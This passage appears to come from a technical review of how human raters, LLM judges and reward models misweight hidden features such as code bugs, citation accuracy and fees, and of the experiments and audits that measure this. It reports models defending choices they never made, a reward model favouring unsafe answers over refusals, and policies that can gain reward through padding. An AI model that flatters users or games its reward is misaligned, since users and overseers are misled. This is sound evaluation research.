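Developers often use AI models in place of human raters, so Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Skywork-Critic was trained as a judge, while Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were general-purpose models. Each model received each pair in both orders but could not open the sources. The table shows the change in the probability of winning, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

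| Feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources (SciArena) | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations (SciArena) | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length (SciArena) | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Content the other answer lacks (SciArena) | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Mismatched references (ResearchQA) | −10.1 | +0.1* | −2.3* | +0.4* | +1.2* |

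The three general-purpose models strongly favoured longer answers, but the researchers did not. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions. None of the judges clearly penalised mismatched references, even though these were visible in the text.

Part of the difference in effect size may come from consistency. If a judge has the same preferences as a group of people but applies them with less randomness, all its effects will be larger. But greater consistency cannot explain why Skywork penalised extra citations far more than the other judges did, or why its weight on length was close to zero.

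Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the rest of each answer unchanged. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles lowered the model judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered preference more than future years, even though a future publication year is obviously wrong. Swapping links between references, so that the links no longer led to the named papers, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. The judges therefore responded much more to how a reference looked than to whether its link was correct. A developer who uses such models to label data could add their blind spots to those of human raters.

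### Finding the rewarded features without a list

These regressions can only find features that somebody thought to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, WIMHF, that finds the features automatically, and applies it to seven preference datasets.

The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning and style. The analyst then subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, is trained on all the differences to reconstruct each one from a few active features. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features for a dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive feature value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

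At this stage the features are only numbers. To name a feature, the analyst shows a language model five pairs for which its value is large and asks what distinguishes the responses. A second model uses the proposed description to label 300 other pairs, and the analyst drops the feature if these labels do not correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature relates to the votes, with length held fixed.

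The table gives some of the results, as the change in the probability of winning when a response has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (early Anthropic data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
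| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Raters in different datasets often wanted opposite things. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped in Chatbot Arena, but PRISM's raters disliked it. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore get an average weight that fits no group of raters.

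The correlation for sustainability is misleading. When Movva and colleagues read the responses, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the votes, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes might still penalise the topic when a user does ask about it.

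The large penalty for refusals in Chatbot Arena affected a reward model trained on the votes. In many of the pairs with high values for this feature, one response was a justified refusal and the other was an unsafe answer, and users usually chose the unsafe answer. The reward model scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. After the team reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

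WIMHF can also measure how much raters differ. In Community Alignment, where some people rated hundreds of conversations, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight in a mixed-effects regression. Annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With a score for a hidden feature, the same regression could show whether a few raters reward it strongly while the rest ignore it. This requires enough votes from each person, which PRISM did not have.

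### What automatic discovery can miss

This method can fail at several stages to detect a feature that raters ignore. The embedding may not contain the feature. Movva and colleagues consider text embeddings unlikely to encode correctness, and before the analysis they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the shop owner's request would not have been in the data. Whether a citation supports a claim depends on the cited page, which is not part of the response.

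Even if the embedding slightly reflects a bug, the autoencoder may leave it out. With only 32 features to reconstruct the differences between thousands of responses, it tends to capture large and frequent contrasts, such as lists versus paragraphs. A faulty date comparison changes only a few characters, so it would contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

If a hidden feature did survive to the final regression, its weight would be near zero because raters had overlooked it. Features that raters noticed but had no view on would also have weights near zero. An analyst could look for candidates for hidden features among all those with near-zero weights, because the autoencoder finds its features without using the votes. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that made their advice depend on the user's circumstances gained only 1 point, which was not significant. But the analyst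 would need some other reason to think that raters would care about a feature if they noticed it.

The method leaves some of the votes unexplained. Given one pair that response A won and one that B won, the features ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 77% for a reward model trained on the same votes and 50% for guessing. The gap was widest in HH-RLHF, where the features scored 59% and the reward model 79%. Movva and colleagues suggest that correctness specific to the request may explain part of the gap. If so, raters rewarded some correctness that the method missed, and its absence from the list is not evidence that they ignored it.

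WIMHF can still help an analyst who has scored the hidden feature by other means, such as running the program to test its correctness or opening the source to check that it supports the claim. A visible feature that nobody thought to measure could distort the hidden feature's weight in the regression. Including the features that the autoencoder finds as additional controls can reduce this risk.

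## Testing by experiment whether raters would care if they saw

Existing votes cannot show whether raters missed the bugs (a small m) or noticed them and did not mind (a small b). A researcher can find out by telling only some of the raters about the bugs.

### The disclosure experiment

The researcher takes two versions of a program that are identical except for one bug, and has raters compare each with the same third program, which is about as good as the version without the bug. She randomly splits the raters into two groups. One group sees the answers as usual. The other also sees test results for both answers, with a plain statement of what goes wrong, such as "discards newer records from October on". For citations, the second group would see whether the source supports the claim. For the two internet plans in the earlier example, it would see the total cost for the year, $275 or $240.

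Suppose the program wins this share of its comparisons:

| | Raters who see only the answers | Raters who also see test results |
|---|---|---|
| Version without the bug | 50% | 50% |
| Version with the bug | 40% | 17% |
| Drop in log-odds due to the bug | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Dividing 0.4 by 1.6 gives an attention share m of 0.25. If the drop had been 0.4 in both groups, m would be 1, and the developer would have to accept that these raters don't care much about this bug.

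The test results have to cover both answers, because raters who see warnings on some programs will assume the others are fine. Each rater should also stay in one group, since someone who has just seen a failed test will look harder for bugs in the next pair.

With 400 independent votes in each of the four cells, the 95% interval for m would run from about 0.07 to 0.43. Most of this uncertainty comes from the raters who see only the answers, so extra votes are more useful from that group. The experiment also needs many different bugs, because an m estimated from conspicuous bugs would be too high for subtle ones.

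Seeing test results might also make raters more careful about everything, which would raise the weight they give every feature. The researcher can check this with pairs that differ only in a visible feature unrelated to correctness, such as a friendly greeting. Length would be a poor choice, because raters may treat it as a sign of correctness.

### Does an announcement make the fact too prominent?

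A rater who reads "fails 1 of 14 tests" directly above a program may give the failure more weight than if she had found it herself. The 1.6 would then overstate b, and the true m would be higher than 0.25. Chetty and his colleagues had a similar worry about their extra price tags. In this example, however, the announcement would have to quadruple the bug's weight for the uninformed raters to have been fully attentive.

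The researcher can estimate the exaggeration by displaying a neutral fact, such as word count, just as prominently. Raters can already see roughly how long an answer is, so any rise in the weight of word count must come mostly from the display. If displaying the count raises the weight of a hundred words from 0.4 to 0.6, the display inflates weights by half. Dividing the bug's informed weight by 1.5 lowers it to 1.07 and raises m to 0.375. This assumes that the display inflates both weights by the same proportion, which may not hold because a failed test sounds more alarming than a word count.

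Raters may also guess that the researcher wants them to punish the bug. Letting raters keep and use the answer they choose can reduce this problem, because it gives them a stake in the choice. For the shop owner's request, the researcher could recruit people who have customer lists to clean. A bonus for choosing the program that passes the tests would not work, because it would make raters care about the tests even if they otherwise wouldn't.

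Another reply is to vary how prominently the fact is disclosed. Suppose raters give the bug a weight of 0.4 with no disclosure, 1.1 with a link to the test results, 1.5 with a line of ordinary type and 1.6 with a red banner. The weight levels off near 1.5, which suggests that raters who have understood the fact give it about that weight. If the weight kept rising with more prominent disclosure, the researcher could report only a range. A short question after the vote, such as which program failed a test, would show whether each rater had taken in the fact.

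### Error marks and overall scores

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared the scores that raters gave with the errors that other people found. They collected 900 outputs for three tasks: summarising news, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the outputs, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each output for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, stating something false (factuality) and misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency).

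They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, using a Lasso regression, which pulls all weights towards zero and drops the weakest. Six kinds of error had an effect. Refusal had the largest weight, while factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The kinds that dropped out occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the result does not mean that raters tolerate them.

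Readers notice a refusal at once but have to check a false statement, so we would expect these weights if raters were inattentive. But raters might also mind a wrong detail in a product description less than getting no description at all. Crowdworkers' agreement on the error marks was 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factuality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The noise in the factuality marks would shrink the weight on factuality even if the raters who gave overall scores had noticed every false statement.

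Those raters earned £0.30 for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than a minute and a half on a pair. That included the time to read the request, which could contain a whole news article.

Even so, the raters passed the usual test of attention. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored these lower than the genuine response over 97% of the time. Anyone who reads such a response can see that it is on the wrong subject, so the test catches raters who click without reading but misses those who read without verifying. That second kind of inattention is what causes features that are hard to see to be undervalued.

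Crowdworkers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of a response and then find errors to match.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They generated 1,500 more outputs by instructing the models to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Raters could not see these instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each error, excluding refusals.

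| Instruction to the model | False statements: crowdworkers | False statements: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Although the crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, they marked false statements at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary outputs and at less than a tenth in assertive ones. The researchers' own rates are rough because the 300 examples were split among five versions of the instructions, about 60 for each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But even if the true error rate was the same throughout, the crowdworkers found fewer errors when the writing was more assertive.

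A third group's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Varying the instructions is a better test. Raters gave slightly higher scores to assertive outputs and the lowest to cautious ones, but the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which could explain part of the low scores.

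The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of people who had not looked for specific errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect. It supports the objection about prominence, because a list of errors changed how people judged. But the same person supplied both the marks and the score, so a general dislike of an output could have influenced both. A disclosure experiment avoids this problem by taking the facts from a test or a citation check. Neither group in this study learned the facts from such a source, so we cannot determine m from the results.

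### Developers judging code with known defects

Early studies of programming answers also found that style could hide errors. According to *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), more than half of ChatGPT's answers to questions from a programming forum were wrong. Participants preferred the human answers overall, but they sometimes chose wrong ChatGPT answers because the writing was articulate and sounded confident.

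Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested 18 software developers on pairs of programs in which one was wrong, slower or insecure. The team determined the right choice without relying on anyone's opinion, using tests for correctness, a count of processor instructions for speed and a code scanner for security. Three developers judged each pair, and the team took the majority choice.

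The developers were most accurate on correctness and less accurate on speed and security. Depending on the category, they left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the pairs unsolved. These figures are for majority votes of three developers, which are usually more accurate than one person's judgment. If the developers erred independently, each chose the better program about 75% of the time in the easiest category and 56% in the hardest.

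Almost all the raters had programmed for more than two years, and they spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair. They took longer over speed and security (9 minutes) than over correctness (6.8 minutes). None reported low confidence in any category, so a developer could not have used their confidence to find the unreliable votes. Liu and colleagues removed comments from the programs by default. They warn that comments written by a model can make faulty code seem right, so raters who see them may do worse.

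Indifference probably doesn't explain these mistakes, because the developers were judging a particular quality, such as security, rather than saying which program they liked. The results suggest that even careful, experienced raters would have a low attention share for security flaws. But these results don't give a value for m, because they don't show how much weight the same developers would give a flaw they knew about when choosing between whole answers.

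Giving raters tools might help more than giving them time. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people can run, test and edit the code from two models before they vote. In five months it collected 14,123 conversations. The team kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns where someone ran the code. They argue that running the code makes votes more reliable, but they did not randomly assign some voters to only read it.

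They did vary the information for model judges. Most agreed more closely with the human votes when they also had the results of running the code, such as screenshots. The human voters had seen those results too, so the improvement shows that what appeared on the screen influenced their votes. It does not show that the votes were more accurate, since a screenshot reveals colours and layout as well as failures. A rater who ran the shop owner's program would have found its bug only by trying October dates. Giving a random half of voters the run button would show how much it changes the weight they give to correctness.

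Time alone can be a poor guide to a rater's quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater, a professional reader with a steady pace. Leaving this person out changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Speed may matter more for code and citations, since judging a story does not involve running tests or opening sources.

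### Fatigue and strain

A rater may check less carefully at the end of a shift than at the beginning. There is some evidence of this from other labelling tasks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in a series of batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the later ones, though the increase was consistent for only two of the three. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement among them fell most steeply.

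Tired people who repeat the last label would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the mix of texts. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run of the same label is 1.5 texts long. It rises to 1.8 if one label applies to 60% of the texts and the others to 20% each. The study also measured sentiment labels rather than choices between answers. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a simulation study, found no published figures on how much fatigue harms performance in specific tasks, so it assumed a value.

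Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that strain may change what raters like as well as how carefully they check. For instance, raters who have spent a long time on distressing material might come to prefer answers that comfort the user first and give advice later. The paper's evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers report repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way.

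Their calculation shows why the effect could matter if it exists. Let f be the share of labels from raters under strain, and δ the change in how often those raters choose the comforting answer. The overall vote then shifts by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even vote becomes 53% for the comforting answer, which raises its log-odds by 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

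Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could prove their hypothesis wrong. The most direct is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which outsiders do not have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against their hypothesis if the labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

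A company could test for both fatigue and strain by running the disclosure experiment at the beginning and end of a shift, with the pairs in random order. If tired raters check less, the bug's weight will fall only for raters who have to find it themselves. If that weight fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while the weight for raters who were told about the bug stayed at 1.6, m would halve to 0.125. If tiredness only makes every choice more random, all the weights will shrink in proportion and m will stay the same. If raters' tastes change, the weight of an announced feature will change relative to the weights of other features that are easy to see.

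### Is there a preference to recover?

The disclosure experiment assumes that raters who know the facts give them a fairly definite weight. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another, gives some reason to doubt this.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of short AI responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each person judged 20 pairs and sometimes had to explain a choice on the next page, which showed only the selected response. In four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 switched trials, or 9%.

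In one trial, a participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Participants did not report 91% of the switches, but in some of those trials they still had a preference. In 34.5% of the trials, the participant's explanation matched their original choice, so they apparently remembered it. In 21%, the explanation matched the switched response, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Nine people who had not objected to any switch described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed a switch without saying so at the time.

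The pairs may also have been similar in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and people easily forget which of two similar responses they chose. Wu would have had to show the same pairs again later to find out whether the original choices were arbitrary, and he suggests such tests of stability over time. Unlike this experiment, annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen. The sample was also small, and the 18 objections came from only 11 people.

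The experiment shows that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence of what she noticed when she voted. A developer therefore cannot replace a disclosure experiment by asking raters whether they considered correctness.

Using models as judges does not remove the problem of unstable judgments, because they can also defend choices they did not make. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the opposite response. When their original reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the conversation contained only its original choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

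Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels may not record a preference at all. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. They distinguish such non-attitudes from preferences people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever seems important at that moment. Other labels come from faults in the task, such as confusing instructions, and the rest reflect genuine preferences.

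Some people in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, 19.9% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 35.7%. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given identical material clearly different scores. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most labels reflect no real preference. PRISM participants also rated responses from up to four models side by side, and the same greeting might deserve a different score when it appears beside different responses.

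PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Ratings within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, because less consistent people gave lower harm ratings on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is more than random noise. The limits of the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

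They also consider whether people were inattentive, and reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. But such checks, like the one Hosking and colleagues used, do not catch raters who read everything without verifying any of it.

### The informed weight as a benchmark

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, which developers may reasonably use. The informed weight can therefore be useful as an average for a given group of raters and a given way of presenting the facts, even if some raters form their preferences only when asked.

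The estimate of m is more useful the less it changes when the researcher rewords the announcement, reverses the order of the answers or repeats the experiment a few weeks later. Suppose the bug has a weight of 0.4 when unannounced and between 1.2 and 1.6 when announced, depending on the wording. Then m, the unannounced weight divided by the announced weight, lies between 0.25 and 0.33, and the raters give the bug too little weight whichever wording is used. If the announced weight instead ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, m could be anywhere from 0.25 to more than 1, and the researcher could not tell whether the raters had been inattentive.

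For some features, a researcher can also check raters' weights against the user's purpose. The shop owner wants to keep her newest records, and somebody choosing an internet plan pays all the fees. If raters' informed weights were unstable, a researcher could still tell people with customer lists about the bug and ask which program they would use, or calculate what each plan costs. No similar calculation shows how warmly an assistant should answer a grieving user. If informed weights for warmth also change with the wording, a developer has no good reason to say that a reward model gives warmth too little weight.

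## Auditing the reward model

A reward model is easier to test than a rater. It gives the same text the same score every time, no matter how many answers it has already scored or which one came before. A developer can therefore damage one feature of an answer, leave the rest unchanged, and measure the feature's weight by the change in the score.

### Damaging one feature at a time

The developer starts with counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the hidden feature. Code is the easiest case because a script can make the change. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of models that learn to find bugs, starts from correct solutions to 974 short programming problems. A script makes one change to each solution, such as swapping a comparison, shifting a range by one or dropping a condition. An altered copy counts as a bug only if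 it fails at least one hidden test and the original passes them all. This left 7,358 bugs in 726 problems.

These bugs are all small slips, but the shop owner's program compares dates as text throughout, which is a different kind of fault. The developer should therefore also collect bugs from the policy's own answers and repair each with the smallest edit that passes the tests.

For citations, the developer replaces the cited source with a real one on the same subject, in the same format, that does not support the claim. For the internet plan with a $20 set-up fee, she replaces the sentence about the fee with a harmless one, such as "You can sign up online or by phone." The new sentence is equally long so that length does not affect the comparison. This pair tests whether the reward model scores a response higher for telling the user about the fee. Changing the fee from $20 to $200 would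 test whether it scores a response higher for offering a cheaper plan.

The developer then makes pairs that differ only in a visible feature, such as a hundred extra words of explanation that add no information. *DynaCF* (2026), which tests reward models for reliance on surface cues, has automatic checks for such pairs. For code, the checks discard a rewritten answer that shares less than 75% of its tokens (words and word fragments) with the original, or that changes any number. These checks would not work for bugs, because they would reject a range that is off by one, where a number has changed, and accept a swapped comparison as harmless.

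### From rewards to a price

The hidden feature's weight in the reward model is the average fall in reward when that feature is damaged, and the weight of length is the average rise when the extra words are added. The ratio of the first to the second is the hidden feature's price relative to length. The table continues the example of the shop owner's program, with illustrative numbers.

| | Labels | Reward model |
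|---|---|---|
| Loss from the bug | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a hundred extra words | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Price of correctness | 0.50 (50 words) | 0.25 (25 words) |

Informed raters valued fixing the bug as much as 500 extra words. The fix was worth only 50 words in the labels and 25 in the reward model. Pass-through is the reward model's value divided by the labels' value, or 25 / 50 = 0.5. A policy trained on this reward model gains as much from adding 25 words as from fixing the bug.

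The weight on correctness relative to length halved between the labels and the reward model. The weight on correctness itself fell by only a quarter, and the rest of the change came from the weight on length, which rose by half. Measuring correctness against a second visible feature would show this. If a friendly greeting has a weight of 0.1 in both the labels and the reward model, the pass-through is 0.75 measured in greetings, compared with 0.5 measured in length. The developer should report both figures, because an exaggerated weight on length needs a different repair from a neglected weight on correctness.

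Small audits can be very imprecise. If the effect of a bug varies between programs with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the average loss with 400 pairs runs from almost 0 to 0.30. Pass-through could then be anything from 0 to 1, even if the other three numbers in the table are exact. With 3,600 pairs, pass-through would lie between 0.34 and 0.66. Several bugs in the same program provide less information than the same number in different programs.

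The two columns should also measure the same thing. A regression on existing votes compares long answers with short ones that differ in many other ways, whereas the audit only adds words. The comparison is cleanest when raters vote on the same pairs that the reward model scores.

### When the rewrite changes too much

A script can break a program, but making an answer vaguer or more polite takes a person or a language model, and models tend to change other things as well. They do this even when fixing code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how far models' repairs go beyond the changes a bug requires, and lower scores are better. With a generic prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07. A more explicit prompt reduced the unnecessary changes but did not eliminate them, with scores of 0.16 and 0.06.

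In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how unintended changes made during a rewrite distort an audit, and they propose a remedy. In one example, a reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typing errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite the review to begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would make it seem that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

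Their remedy is to rewrite the review again, so that it begins with a vowel once more. The second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had corrected spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is that the first letter makes no difference. For an answer y that has the feature, the estimate of the feature's effect is

R(rewrite of the rewrite, feature restored) − R(rewrite, feature removed)

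where R is the reward. For an answer that lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The original answer's own score drops out in both cases.

In a test, Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more errors, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel grew, both when they compared group averages and when they compared originals with single rewrites. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

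The correction can change prices a great deal. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models of the time, they found a much smaller effect of length than group averages had suggested. They argue that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such averages. If the 0.60 in the table came from group averages and double rewriting lowered it to 0.30, the price of correctness in the reward model would be 0.50 and pass-through would be 1.

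Double rewriting is unbiased if accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first condition probably fails for bugs, because a model may alter only one line to insert a bug but tidy the whole program when repairing it. If the bug lowers the reward by 0.15 and the tidying raises it by 0.30, comparing the two rewrites gives 0.45, three times the true weight. A script that changes one operator avoids this problem. Double rewriting is more useful for visible features and for features of prose that no script can alter.

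The developer also has to choose which answers to rewrite. Reber and colleagues point out that removing a feature from answers that have it can change the reward by a different amount than adding it to answers that lack it. For training, the more relevant figure is usually how much reward the policy would gain by fixing its own faulty answers.

### Three faults behind a low price

A feature can have little effect on a reward model's score for three reasons. The labels may undervalue the feature, the model may be unable to detect it, or the model may detect it but make little use of it when scoring. Each cause produces a different pattern of results across three tests.

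| Fault | Price in the labels | Classifier on internal states | Retraining on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels underprice the feature | Below the informed price | Finds the bug | Price rises |
| Reward model cannot detect it | Can be correct | Close to guessing | Price barely rises on new programs |
| Reward model detects it but does not use it | Can be correct | Finds the bug | Price rises |

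The regression or experiment on raters measures the weight they give a feature in their labels, and the disclosure experiment measures the weight they give it when informed. If the weight in the labels is far too low and pass-through is close to 1, the reward model reproduces the raters' error, and the developer has to fix the labels.

The classifier tests whether the reward model's internal state contains information about bugs. The developer records the state from which the model computes the reward for thousands of correct and buggy programs, trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on problems it has not seen. Accuracy of 55% means the state contains little information about bugs that the reward could use. If accuracy is 85% but bugs hardly change the reward, the information is there and the reward barely reflects it. The test set should include natural bugs,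 because a classifier could learn to recognise the odd look of altered code instead of the bugs themselves.

Retraining can also test whether the reward model misses bugs or detects them but gives them too little weight. The developer corrects a set of labels by running the programs, retrains the reward model on them, and measures again how much a bug lowers the reward on new programs. If she retrains the whole model, it may learn to detect bugs that it previously missed. Retraining only the last layer, which computes the reward, prevents this because the model's internal states stay the same. If bugs then lower the reward more than before, the information needed to detect them must already have been in those states.

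A reward model can penalize bugs only to the extent that it detects them. Before further training, the small coding model in *Honesty Is a Race* called 62% of buggy programs buggy, but also 29% of correct ones. If a reward model subtracted 2.0 points (the informed weight) from every program this model called buggy, buggy programs would lose on average only 2.0 × (0.62 − 0.29), or 0.66, points more than correct ones. The model may have more information about bugs than its answers show, which is a reason to use the classifier as well.

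The developer can often predict the result of swapping a cited source, because a reward model that reads only the answer has no access to the linked page's contents, unless the page's title reveals them or the model learned them in training. Correcting the labels would not help much, because the reward model needs the source, or the result of checking it, as part of its input.

### An early audit of intended and accidental features

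Researchers have so far audited visible features far more than hidden ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied a small reward model, with 435 million parameters, before and after training on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were intended targets of the training, helpfulness and harmlessness. The team calls the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, "spoilers". They used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the reward.

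Training raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The ratio of the harmlessness effect to the eloquence effect therefore rose from a negative value to about 2.6. This shows that preference labels can considerably increase the relative weight of an intended feature when raters reward it.

Even so, the trained model gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the raters before this training and disagreed afterwards. The raters may have been wrong in some of these cases. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. In many pairs, the two answers were also nearly indistinguishable.

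The team also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%, and a change in how positive the text sounded was the only significant cause. But the main results come from a regression on existing texts, so they could include the effects of features that nobody labelled. Because GPT-4 Turbo assigned all the labels by reading the texts, the audit could not measure the weight of any fault that GPT-4 Turbo missed.

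### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to audit four reward models trained on the same preference data, assembled by Skywork, a developer of open reward models. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took the majority judgment of three people on each pair. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%.

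People also liked the structured versions, so the 89.5% is less alarming than it sounds. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. The average rate was 39.4%, and for vagueness and jargon it was more than half. Vagueness is the closest of the five to a feature that raters miss. A vague answer can touch on many points and look thorough, and a reader has to notice that it makes no specific claim about any of them.

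No reward model could reach the zero disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as the ideal. If each person independently has a 65% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority of three chooses it 72% of the time (leaving ties aside), and a perfect reward model would still disagree with the majority on 28% of pairs. Random human errors alone cannot push disagreement above 50%, so they do not fully explain the higher rates for vagueness and jargon.

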